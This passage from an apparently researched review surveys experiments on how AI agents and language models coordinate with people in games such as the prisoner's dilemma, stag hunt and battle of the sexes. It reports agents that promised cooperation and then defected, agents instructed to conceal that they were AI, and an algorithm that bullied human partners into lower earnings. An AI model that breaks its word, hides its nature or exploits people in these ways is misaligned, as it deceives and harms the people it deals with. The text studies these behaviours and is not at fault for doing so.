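Developers can also change how the AI behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play a prisoner's dilemma ten times, each time with a new partner. The partners were either other students or agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Before each choice, both players sent two messages. Two cooperators got 70 points each, and two defectors got 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10.

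The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. A "selfish" agent cared only about its own payoff. A "cooperative" agent tried to do well for both players. A "fair" agent valued fairness and the other player's payoff but gave somewhat more weight to its own. An earlier version of the study, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), includes the exact wording of the personas.

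Half of the students knew whether their partners were people or "intelligent machines". These students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people. They cooperated less with cooperative agents, and least with selfish ones. The pattern was similar among the students who did not know what their partners were.

The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, so students could safely exploit them. Students who played with these agents were divided over whether other students would cooperate in return, while those who played with fair agents mostly expected them to. Fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected, usually to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond to agents that show goodwill but are ready to withdraw it, which resembles how people treat each other.

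However, the fair agents also reached more agreements to cooperate than the other agents did and sent different messages, so the experiment cannot show that breaking promises helped. A developer would also have to justify an agent that breaks its word to some users to get better treatment from others.

The fair persona's advantage may not carry over to a stag hunt, where nobody gains by betraying a partner who hunts Stag. The same caveat applies to the advantage of discriminating AI in simulations.

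### The disclosure dilemma

Developers face a dilemma because people have a strong claim to know when they are dealing with an AI, but Dvorak and colleagues found that people's reactions caused the largest losses when they knew. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires transparency about AI-generated content, and argue that such rules may have unintended negative effects unless people also have good reasons to trust the systems.

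Disclosing the AI hurts its user more than the person on the other side. Suppose people cooperate with a hidden ChatGPT 76% of the time and with a disclosed one 70% of the time, in a stag hunt with Dvorak and colleagues' payoffs. Since ChatGPT always cooperates, disclosure lowers its user's average payoff by 0.42 points and the other person's by 0.18. The user and the developer therefore have more reason to want the AI hidden than the other person does.

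Hiding an AI also keeps people from being cautious when caution would help them. If the AI always played safe in that stag hunt, a person who cooperated believing their partner was human would get 1 point instead of 4. Hiding the AI may also only delay the loss of trust. In the Bonn experiment, people contributed less when anyone in their group might have been using AI, including members who were not. If hidden AI use becomes common knowledge, people could come to suspect everyone in the same way, and reliable disclosure would then protect coordination between people.

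People can't tell from a label such as "AI" how the model will play, which is part of the problem. A developer could disclose this too, for instance by publishing rules that outsiders can check. Dvorak and colleagues similarly recommend independent testing.

Such information should help most when both sides want to coordinate. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, people might instead infer from it that they can defect without consequences. Conversation may help in that case. In the repeated games of *Playing Against the Machine*, people who could exchange messages with a partner they knew to be an AI cooperated with it no less than with a person. Wang and colleagues' fair agents also did well when the experimenters disclosed on screen that they were AI. The agents themselves were prompted not to reveal this, and a deployed agent with the same instruction might leave its users uninformed.

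For groups, Atella-Suri and Kube suggest remedies they have not yet tested, including equal access to AI tools and a common recommendation for all members. In their weakest-link game, the common recommendation could be 20 hours, announced publicly.

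## Repeated games between people and machines

In a repeated game, people can watch a machine, respond to it and try to change what it does. The equilibrium they reach depends partly on how the machine tends to play, which may differ from how people play.

### Sharing the blocks

In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) found such a mismatch in a game called the Block Dilemma. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. The blocks differ in colour and shape, and each has a value in cents. A player earns the total value of their three blocks if the blocks all share a colour, all share a shape or have nothing in common. Otherwise, the player loses a quarter of that total.

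The three squares make the best set. One player can take them every round, which Whiting and colleagues call bullying. The players can also take turns, with one getting the squares and the other the triangles, then swapping in the next round. Or both can settle for middling sets that don't conflict. This safe split yields less on average than taking turns, but neither player has to give up the squares now in the hope of getting them later. The game lasted 15 rounds, but the players didn't know this, so either could back up a demand for turns by threatening to spoil the other's next set.

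Forty people played in pairs. None of the ten pairs who couldn't communicate took turns with the squares, and most of their rounds ended in the safe split. Many of the pairs who could communicate took turns, some from the first round. Players who could communicate earned $1.08 per round on average, compared with $0.67 for those who couldn't.

Talking helped people find the best arrangement and enforce it. In one pair, the player who picked first kept taking the squares even after both had worked out that taking turns would earn more. The other player threatened to retaliate and did so in round 6, which left both without a valid set. They took turns from then on. Without talking, a player who gives up the squares can't be sure the other will see this as an offer to take turns rather than as weakness.

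Whiting and colleagues then paired copies of a learning algorithm called S#. Even without communicating, these pairs often ended up taking turns, and they almost never chose the safe split. They also bullied each other more than people did.

In a third study, 45 people played against Tibor, a robot with a screen for a face. Tibor chose its blocks using S#. When it gave no signals, the players cooperated in about a quarter of rounds, counting both turn-taking and the safe split as cooperation. Only 3 of 12 people took turns with it for at least two rounds in a row, and both sides lost money in many rounds.

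Most people did think of taking turns. They could always speak to Tibor using a list of phrases, and 36 of the 45 proposed or agreed to turn-taking at some point. Among those 36, 23 of the 28 who played with a signalling Tibor ended up taking turns, compared with 3 of the 8 who played with a silent one. When Tibor announced its strategy, people's average earnings rose from 46 to 76 cents per round, and Tibor's from 76 cents to $1.04. Tibor's facial expressions and remarks about its feelings also increased cooperation, even when it didn't talk about strategy.

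To test whether people cooperated less with Tibor simply because it was a robot, Whiting and colleagues had ten more people play, without communicating, against a person who secretly followed S#'s instructions. The results resembled those with the silent robot, and there was significantly more fighting than between ordinary pairs of people. The algorithm's strategy therefore seems to be the main cause of the lower cooperation, although the groups were small and the studies covered only one game and one algorithm.

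Because of the mismatch, people earned about half as much with the silent robot or the hidden algorithm as with another person. The algorithm earned about as much as a human partner did, because its bullying often succeeded. A developer who looked only at the algorithm's earnings would have seen little wrong.

### Why the algorithm held out for more

S# starts with a list of strategies and calculates how much each could earn per round if the partner went along with it. It considers only strategies that could earn at least its aspiration level, its estimate of what it can earn. This level starts high and moves towards what the algorithm actually earns. In the Block Dilemma, the safe split at first earns less than this level, so S# tries bullying or taking turns instead.

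For example, suppose the aspiration level starts at 100 cents and moves a tenth of the way towards actual earnings after each round. If the safe split pays 70 cents and the algorithm earns 20 cents a round while fighting, its level falls to 92, 85, 78, 72 and then 67 cents, so it starts to consider the safe split after five rounds. But if bullying earns an average of 75 cents a round, the level never falls to 70. Something like this may have happened with Tibor. It averaged 76 cents when it didn't announce its strategy, which was more than people earned with each other when they couldn't talk.

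High aspirations help when both players have them, because neither settles for the safe split before trying something better. When an algorithm with high aspirations plays a cautious person, they lead to conflict. A developer could lower the algorithm's starting aspiration level, but two copies of it might then stop at the safe split, as people do.

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, had already found that S# needed speech to cooperate consistently with people. They compared 25 algorithms in a wide range of repeated games, and a version of S# without speech performed best overall. It learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but it and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in less than 30% of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other either.

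Crandall and colleagues then let the algorithm send stock messages about its plans and consider its partner's proposals. In their final study, 66 people played three games through a screen that hid whether the partner was a person. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when two people played each other and when a person played S#. Pairs of S# still did best, partly because people sometimes broke their promises or abandoned cooperation that was already working.

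Whiting and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is for the machine to predict what people will do and adapt to it. Training on human conventions is one way to do this, but in the Block Dilemma, adapting to people would mean accepting the safe split when nobody can talk. The second is for the machine to keep aiming for the better outcome while making it seem less risky to people, as Tibor did by announcing its plans.

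### A partner that always wants football

Language models can also be inflexible. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the battle of the sexes. If both players chose football, GPT-4 got 10 points and its partner 7. If both chose ballet, the scores were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither scored.

People often solve this game by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues programmed a partner that alternated between football and ballet. GPT-4 chose football every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner earned 35. If GPT-4 had alternated too, each would have earned 85.

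*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) points out that taking turns is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If one player follows the pattern, the other gets nothing in any round where they depart from it and gains nothing later. Unlike cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, taking turns doesn't require a threat, and it works even when both players know which round is last.

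When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it did so correctly from round 5. But it still chose football unless they told it to make a prediction before choosing, in which case it began to alternate from round 5. Without that instruction, it failed to alternate even when they changed the names or order of the options, or the story around the game.

Akata and colleagues tested the predict-first prompt with 195 people, who each played either ordinary GPT-4 or the prompted version. People matched the prompted version's choices more often, scored higher with it, and were more likely to think it was human. This improvement didn't require retraining the model.

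GPT-4's stubbornness lost it points only because its partner refused to give in. If the partner had always gone along with football, GPT-4 would have earned 100 points and the partner 70. A person who cares only about points and is sure that the model will never change its choice will score highest by giving in, so a stubborn model can end up with the larger share even if nobody designed it to seek one.

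*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey published in October 2026, still uses GPT-4, a model from 2023, as the example of how models play this game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, many of them much newer, against each other and against fixed strategies. Their coordination rates were fairly similar, at 62% to 85%, but these rates combine several games, so they don't show whether the models take turns.

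Other recent results suggest that models seldom take turns with each other. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models negotiated over the same scenario for four rounds. The higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16% of the time, and alternated through all four rounds in 2% of cases. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), Qwen and Granite agents switched their choice almost every round when they couldn't exchange messages. One of the games resembled sharing a chore, so taking turns would mean that one agent works while the other rests. But at least 80% of the pairs that switched every round switched together, both working and then both resting. A model that fails to take turns with another model might still follow a person who does, but these experiments did not test that.

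### Letting the person lead

S# and GPT-4 differed from people in how readily they adapted to a partner. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) changed an AI's speed of adaptation and found that it affected the outcome. Participants moved a cursor to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's size showed their cost, which depended on the cursor's position and on a choice by the AI that they couldn't see. The AI kept adjusting its choice to lower its own cost, and its adaptation rate determined how large each adjustment was.

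The game has a Stackelberg equilibrium as well as a Nash equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (here, the person) leads by choosing first, and the other follows with the best reply. The leader chooses whatever gives them the best outcome after that reply.

The person's best cursor position is on one side of the screen if the AI stays put and on the other side if the AI responds. With a slow AI, a person who moves away from the Nash equilibrium sees the circle grow and moves back. With a fast AI, the AI's response to the same move shrinks the circle, so the person keeps going. People can therefore find the Stackelberg equilibrium by trial and error, without knowing anything about the AI's goals.

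Isa and colleagues tested AI adaptation rates from 0 to 1. If the AI made 60 adjustments per second, the speed at which the experiment recorded data, it would cover about 6% of the distance to its best reply in one second at a rate of 0.001, 45% at 0.01 and nearly all of it at 0.1. The 30 participants in the main version ended up near the Nash equilibrium at 0.001, about halfway between the two equilibria at 0.01, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1. The participants' costs in the game fell as the AI adapted faster.

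The AI did best at the middle rate. The experiment's formulas give it the same cost at both equilibria, but its cost was close to the minimum halfway between them. A developer who cared only about the AI's cost would therefore choose the middle rate, while one who wanted to help the user would choose a faster one.

The display also affected the outcome. Another 30 people saw a map of how much better or worse nearby cursor positions would be for them if the AI's action stayed the same. They ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for the person. The map was accurate at each moment but left out how the AI would respond, so it could mislead people about where to move.

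The adaptation rate changed whether the game worked as if both players chose at once or as if the person chose first. It did not select between Nash equilibria, because this game has only one. In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, leading can determine which Nash equilibrium the players reach. A model leads if it always chooses football, since a partner who wants to match it has to do the same, but it lets the person lead if it copies the person's last choice.

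### One conversation before the game

*Playing Against the Machine* found that conversation can have a large effect even when the model, in this case GPT-5.2, already cooperates. Each of the 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80% chance of another round after every round. Players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing.

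Both cooperation and defection can be equilibria here. Suppose, as in Skyrms's example, that players choose only between Trigger and Always Defect. Over an expected five rounds, the totals are:

| | Other plays Trigger | Other plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 150, 150 | 68, 105 |
| Always Defect | 105, 68 | 85, 85 |

A player does better by choosing Trigger if they think the other player is at least 27% likely to choose it too, so cooperation is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

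Yet people who knew they were playing an AI and couldn't chat with it cooperated in only 49% of rounds. Their caution was a mistake, because GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in the first round and then mostly copied the person's last move. Against a partner that does this, a person who always cooperates earns 150 points over five rounds, compared with 105 for one who always defects.

A single chat before the first round raised people's cooperation to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. The chat probably worked because people learned what to expect. The model often stated a rule for how it would respond to defection, and generally followed it. When cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first.

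Other participants chatted with a person before every round and cooperated 76% of the time. Cooperation was about 8 points higher with the AI, but this difference was on the edge of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups played at different universities, and people had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but 40 with each other.

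People also seemed to play differently with the AI. When they could chat every round, their most common strategy with another person was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, while their most common strategy with the AI was to cooperate whatever it did. But GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so many of these people may have had no reason to retaliate.

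If people stop watching for defection, they could be vulnerable when a developer replaces the model. Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while it rose with Google's newer models. Users therefore can't assume that a new version will behave like the old one. However, those games had a known last round, so the figures don't show which equilibrium the models would select in an open-ended game.

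### Whether experience removes the machine penalty

People learn to cooperate with a reliable AI, at least to some extent. When they couldn't chat with GPT-5.2, both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. However, people playing each other also tend to cooperate more with experience, and no pairs of people in this experiment played without chat, so the rise doesn't show whether experience closed the gap seen in one-shot games. *Playing Against the Machine* also cites a 2024 review by Bonnefon and colleagues that reported a lasting penalty in repeated games.

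Larger groups may show little penalty to begin with. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had 236 people play a ten-round public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Each player received 100 tokens per round, and each token put into the shared pot paid all four players 0.375 tokens apiece. Giving therefore costs the giver money, so the game tests whether a bot disrupts people's willingness to give when others do, rather than which of several equilibria they select.

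Some groups believed that the fourth player was human, and others knew it was an AI. Contributions in both kinds of group started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40. The difference between them was about one token, which could easily be due to chance, and a true difference of more than about four tokens is unlikely. The result did not change when the 44 participants who had doubted what they were told about their group were excluded.

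The bot's behaviour made no significant difference either, whether it gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done or single it out. People might react differently to an AI colleague if they could see that it never contributed.

The two people alongside the bot may also have affected the result. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people believed that all their partners were machines and cooperated less. Letting players punish each other increased cooperation, but the gap closed only when they could also reward each other.

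## What language models choose when they must coordinate

A model can learn from its partner's choices over many rounds, but without that history it has only the description of the problem to go on. Researchers usually study choices made without a history by asking one model the same question many times, or by asking many models, and checking how often the answers match.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tested more than 20 models on the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions from each city. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. As in the human experiments, the instructions were to pick, guess or match. The prompt described the partner as another language model.

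### The coordination index

The coordination index is the chance that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. Suppose ten players split 6, 3 and 1 among three options. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one player and then another. Both chose the most popular option in 6 × 5 = 30 of them, and both chose the second most popular in 3 × 2 = 6. The player who chose the third option matches nobody, so the index is 36/90, or 0.4.

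Matching by luck is easier with fewer options, so researchers often multiply the index by the number of options. For the ten players, this gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Random choice gives about 1 on this normalised index however many options there are, so these players did only slightly better than chance. With five options, perfect agreement would give 5.

The main comparison pooled seven models from three families, Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss. When they tried to match, they did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse in Nottingham. Models from a single family did better, as these normalised scores show:

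| City and prompt | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, plain prompt | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, cultural prompt | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, plain prompt | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, cultural prompt | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

With the plain prompt, Llama models coordinated better than people in Nottingham, and Qwen models did almost as well as those people. Part of the pooled models' shortfall may therefore come from mixing model families that tend to choose differently.

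### Where models and people part ways

One Nottingham question gave five times of the week to choose from, ranging from Monday morning to Saturday night. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. The cultural prompt told each model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham, and asked it to choose what people there would like. With this prompt, nearly all the models' answers were Saturday night, for a score of 4.74 out of 5. Across all the questions, the prompt brought the pooled models to or above the human level.

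Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, but models tended to choose whichever option came first. The cultural prompt didn't help. A prompt to choose the option most unlike the others raised the models' score to 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88, because Ontario is the only option in Canada. But the index measures agreement within a group, so it doesn't measure the mismatch between a model that chooses Ontario and a person who chooses Florida.

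No person played with a model in this study, because the human answers came from data published in 2010. Instead, the study mixed those answers with GPT-oss-120B's and drew pairs from the mixture. In the Nottingham matching task, the mixture's score was 0.87 lower than the score for people alone, and 0.49 lower with the cultural prompt.

Only about half the pairs in such a mixture include both a person and a model, so those pairs must score below the average. If GPT-oss-120B matched itself as often as people matched each other, a person paired with it would score about 0.4 with the plain prompt, which is worse than choosing at random. The cultural prompt would raise that to about 1.2. That prompt made the models coordinate with each other as well as people do, but it probably didn't make GPT-oss-120B coordinate well with a person from Nottingham.

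Models and people also seem to use different cues. In Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B tended to choose central options, such as the middle of a range, while people used a wider mix of cues. GPT-5.2 sorted the answers into these categories, so the split is approximate. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number.

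Raising GPT-oss's reasoning setting from low to medium or high did not reliably improve its scores and sometimes lowered them. The 120B model often wrote a long argument and then defaulted to the first option in a randomly ordered list. With the cultural prompt and high reasoning, it often chose 1978 (the year Nottingham Forest won the football league), a choice that works only if the partner also thinks of football.

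### Questions without a list

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) avoided order effects by asking open questions, such as to name any city or colour. They put 12 of these to 16 models and 301 people in the United States. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching a partner's answer, and others were rewarded for giving a different one. People were paired with other people, and each model with a copy of itself.

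| Task | Two people gave the same answer | Two copies of a model gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match | 31% | 72% |
| Differ | 4% | 27% |

Copies of a model match so often largely because they give the same answers even when they aren't asked to match. But the task does affect their answers. When asked for any positive number, the models answered 1 only 6% of the time, compared with 79% when the task was to match. Mehta and colleagues saw a similar shift towards 1 among people, so 1 may be a focal point that people and models share.

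Trying to match doesn't help every model. Two copies of Claude 4 Sonnet gave the same answer 89% of the time when they could give any answer, but 79% of the time when they were trying to match. Perhaps thinking about the partner sometimes led a copy away from the answer both would otherwise have given. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer at least 92% of the time in every task, including the one that rewarded different answers.

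Ballestero and colleagues also told the models that their partner was either an identical copy or a human. This changed the models' written reasoning but hardly changed their success rates, which suggests that the cultural prompt in the Nottingham experiment worked mainly by pointing to local tastes, and that mentioning a human partner would not have been enough.

Some games have good equilibria in which the players choose differently. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two employers each let an AI read either CVs or cover letters. Able applicants make up 73% of each firm's hires if the AIs read different documents and 69% if they read the same ones. Two copies of a model have difficulty choosing differently. They did better when the prompt told them to list many valid answers and choose one at random, but people were still better at this than models, even when the experimenters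 set the models to produce more varied text.

### Dividing disks

The Bargaining Table, also from *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, adds a conflict over who gets what. Two players have squares on a 9 × 9 board scattered with disks of different values. Without talking, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of that value. Any division of the disks is an equilibrium if both players choose it, so a board with five disks has 32 equilibria.

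The human choices came from 93 students whom Mizrahi and colleagues studied in 2020. Pairing these recorded choices with each other gave the two players totals of 23.8 and 27.6 across the games. When GPT-oss-120B replaced the first player, it earned 29.1 and the student earned 31.7. The model behaved much like a simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player.

Students got most of the benefit of a larger model. In a separate comparison, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B each earned about 28.5 on average, but students averaged 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one.

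A program that claimed every disk earned 37.5, more than GPT-oss-120B, while the students lost 11.1. But the students had made their choices without knowing they would face this program, so they could not respond to it. If they had also claimed every disk, both sides would have lost 20.8. Claiming everything works here only while the other player keeps conceding disks, and we cannot tell from recorded choices how long a live player would do that.

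Changing the 120B model's instructions had a small effect. It earned slightly less (27.3) when told to maximise its own payoff and slightly more (29.1) when told to maximise the joint total.

### What the actions are called

The names of the options can also matter when payoffs differ. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open-weight models play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves for 50 rounds. They then removed the game's name from the prompt, and finally replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The models had to answer at once, without written reasoning, and cooperated at these rates:

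| Model | Named game | Unnamed game, same action names | Circle and Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 51% | 72% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated at least 89% of the time in every version that kept the name "Cooperate", including one with different payoffs. With neutral names, they cooperated only some of the time. In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral names, their cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 39%.

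Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared the models' play with mutual defection, which is the only equilibrium of a single round. But the prompt mentioned "many rounds" and didn't specify a last one. With their payoffs, cooperation can also be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one half. So the larger models may have been playing an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the action names may have determined which one.

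The outcome also depended on the partner. When one of the larger models played the named game against Llama-3 8B, which defected from the start, the pair ended up defecting. Pairs of different large models cooperated throughout.

These are old models, and not all newer ones depend on the word "cooperate". Affonso labelled the choices with neutral letters in random order, and Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 71.5% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round but in none in the tenth and final round, so it was also responding to the structure of the game.

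### Whose favourite wins

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also had the models play the battle of the sexes. Player A got 2 points and player B got 1 if both chose opera, and the scores were reversed if both chose football. When the models chose simultaneously, most pairs settled on opera, including nearly all pairs of different models, even though player B could see in its prompt that it would score more from football. A pair that always chooses opera earns 100 points for A and 50 for B over 50 rounds.

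Whichever model played B accepted opera, so the outcome depended on the seat. But opera was also listed first, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the seat from the effect of list order. When the models reasoned in writing first, player B held out for football more often and the pairs matched less often.

With randomness switched off, two copies of Qwen2.5 32B alternated between opera and football, but out of step, so they chose different events in all 50 rounds.

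The order in which options are listed still affects some newer models' choices. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested some newer models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When answering immediately, Gemma 4 31B chose the first-listed letter 78% of the time. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning showed no preference for either position but favoured some letters over others. Matching pennies isn't a coordination game, so these preferences could be stronger or weaker when models are trying to coordinate.

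### Which stag hunt equilibrium models choose

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's stag hunt, which used Skyrms's payoffs, all four models settled on Stag when they played copies of themselves and answered at once. Stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but human groups often give up on it when the payoffs are this risky.

The models may have chosen Stag because they recognised the game. The prompt called it Stag Hunt and named the actions Stag and Hare. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not repeat the game with the actions renamed Circle and Square. Affonso's stag hunts used neutral letters for the actions, but the combined coordination rates don't show which equilibrium the models chose.

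In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, to test whether false information would push groups towards Hare. Up to five copies of a model chose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. In the main version, a hunt by five agents succeeded if at least three chose Stag. Choosing Stag earned 4 if the hunt succeeded and nothing if it failed, while choosing Hare always earned 2.

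The experimenters secretly reversed some agents' choices. If such an agent chose Stag, the others saw Hare, along with a made-up reason for it, and Hare was also the action that counted. The results were:

| Agents with reversed choices | Hunts that would have succeeded on the original choices | Hunts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of this collapse comes directly from the reversals. If all five agents choose Stag and the experimenters reverse three of those choices, only two Stag choices remain. The agents' own choices changed much less, though agents were more likely to choose Stag when more of the earlier reports were Stag. Liu and colleagues always changed the report and the action together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of false reports.

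The agents' persistence could lower their scores. By one of the study's measures, agents whose choices were left alone averaged 1.44 points when 80% of agents had their choices reversed. They would have scored 2 by always hunting Hare.

The game and the prompt both favoured Stag. If each of the other four agents is equally likely to choose either option, at least two will choose Stag 69% of the time, so Stag has an expected payoff of 2.75. The prompt also included an instruction to help the group reach the "best equilibrium". The high rate of Stag choices therefore doesn't show that these models would choose the payoff-dominant option if it had a lower expected payoff than the alternative, or if the prompt didn't ask for the best equilibrium.

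A puzzle that spread online in April 2026 has prompted similar claims about the newest models. Everyone presses a red or a blue button. If most people press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) noticed that models often chose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length, but called the results inconclusive and sensitive to wording. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, three of four models chose red, while another Opper poll split evenly. These polls are only anecdotal evidence because each model voted once. The puzzle is also a poor test of payoff dominance, because everyone survives whether all press red or all press blue.

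### Wording as a lever and a weak point

A developer can change a model's choice by adding a sentence to its prompt, without retraining it. The cultural prompt did this in the Nottingham experiment, and *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) added "You are risk averse." to a stag hunt prompt to push a model towards Hare. The developer can also use different wording for different users.

But a prompt that helps in one case may do little in another. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* also asked models to predict where missing hikers had turned up, with or without advice to look for places that stand out on the map. Over all 65 cases, the best version of the advice reduced the average error by only 11 metres. It reduced the error by 170 metres, from 2,580, in cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near such a place, but someone still searching for a hiker wouldn't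 know whether theirs was one of those cases.

Changing a model's internal activity directly can also have unexpected effects. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a pattern of activity in Llama-3 8B that, when strengthened, made the model more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, strengthening the same pattern moved the model towards Hare. A developer that tunes a model to cooperate in one game should check how it behaves in others.

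The order in which an interface lists options can affect coordination, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose Gemma 4 31B's tendency to choose the first option 78% of the time carried over to a coordination game with two options. Two copies that saw the options in the same order would match 66% of the time, but if one copy saw them in reverse, they would match only 34% of the time. A user and an agent could also have trouble coordinating if the user's screen sorts shared folders by date and the agent receives them alphabetically.

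Whoever writes the list may also gain from choosing its order. A marketplace that wants two buying agents to settle on a particular supplier could list that supplier first, without changing any prices or telling either agent what to do. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* warns that cultural prompts could likewise be used to manipulate people's choices or make them more alike.

Shuffling the options separately for each agent would remove the advantage of coming first, but also the cue that lets the agents match. It would be better to shuffle the list once and show both agents the same order. Then, if two agents in the battle of the sexes always chose the first option, they would match every time, and each would get its favourite about half the time.

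## Training that changes which equilibrium is reached

Changing a prompt or a menu affects one product, while training affects how a model plays in every product that uses it. Researchers have trained agents to value their partner's payoff, to follow conventions a group already has, and to avoid conventions that a stranger could not guess. They first tried these methods on small game-playing programs. Ordinary post-training also changes how language models play repeated games, though it mostly has other aims.

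### Valuing the partner's payoff

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) changed what an agent tries to maximise. A prosocial agent values an outcome at (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times its partner's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 1/2 weighs both payoffs equally.

In Skyrms's stag hunt, an agent that weights both hunters' payoffs equally still values a shared stag at 4 and two hares at 3. It values an outcome where only one hunter gets a hare and the other gets nothing at 1.5, whichever hunter gets the hare. If it thinks its partner will hunt Stag with probability p, Stag is worth 1.5 + 2.5p and Hare is worth 3 − 1.5p. Stag is therefore better when p is above 3/8, whereas for a selfish agent p must be above 3/4.

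The threshold falls because a prosocial agent that leaves its partner alone with the stag counts the partner's loss of 4 as well as its own loss of 1, while a selfish agent counts only its own. In general the threshold is 3(1 − α)/4, which reaches zero only if the agent ignores its own payoff altogether.

One prosocial agent can get a selfish partner to hunt Stag if the partner is still learning. Suppose the agent is 50% sure that its partner will hunt Stag, the partner is 70% sure that the agent will, and after each round each belief moves a tenth of the way towards what the other player just did. Two selfish hunters with these beliefs would hunt Hare every round. The prosocial agent hunts Stag and gets nothing for two rounds, after which the partner is about 76% sure and joins in. By then the agent has earned six points less than it would have by hunting Hare, but it earns one point more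 per round from then on. If the partner had also started at 50%, the agent would have switched to Hare after three rounds, with the partner still only 64% sure.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that Stag's basin of attraction grows as either player becomes more prosocial. In their simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

Larger groups were harder to shift to the better equilibrium. When four agents each played only with a central fifth agent, making that agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that all five would hunt Stag. But a single prosocial agent had little influence when all five played with each other. In a game like van Huyck and colleagues' minimum-effort game, the group coordinated poorly even when all five agents were prosocial.

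### Learning a convention that already exists

Even a driver who cares about others needs to know which side of the road they use, because either side works as long as everyone picks the same one. An agent trained by self-play (against copies of itself) may settle on the wrong side. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained groups of ten simulated drivers this way. Some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and drivers did badly when placed in a group that kept to the opposite side.

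To fix this, they trained the agent both to reach its destinations and to match a few recorded moves from the group it would join. Twenty moves, two from each driver, were enough for it to learn the group's convention. Copying the same twenty moves without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

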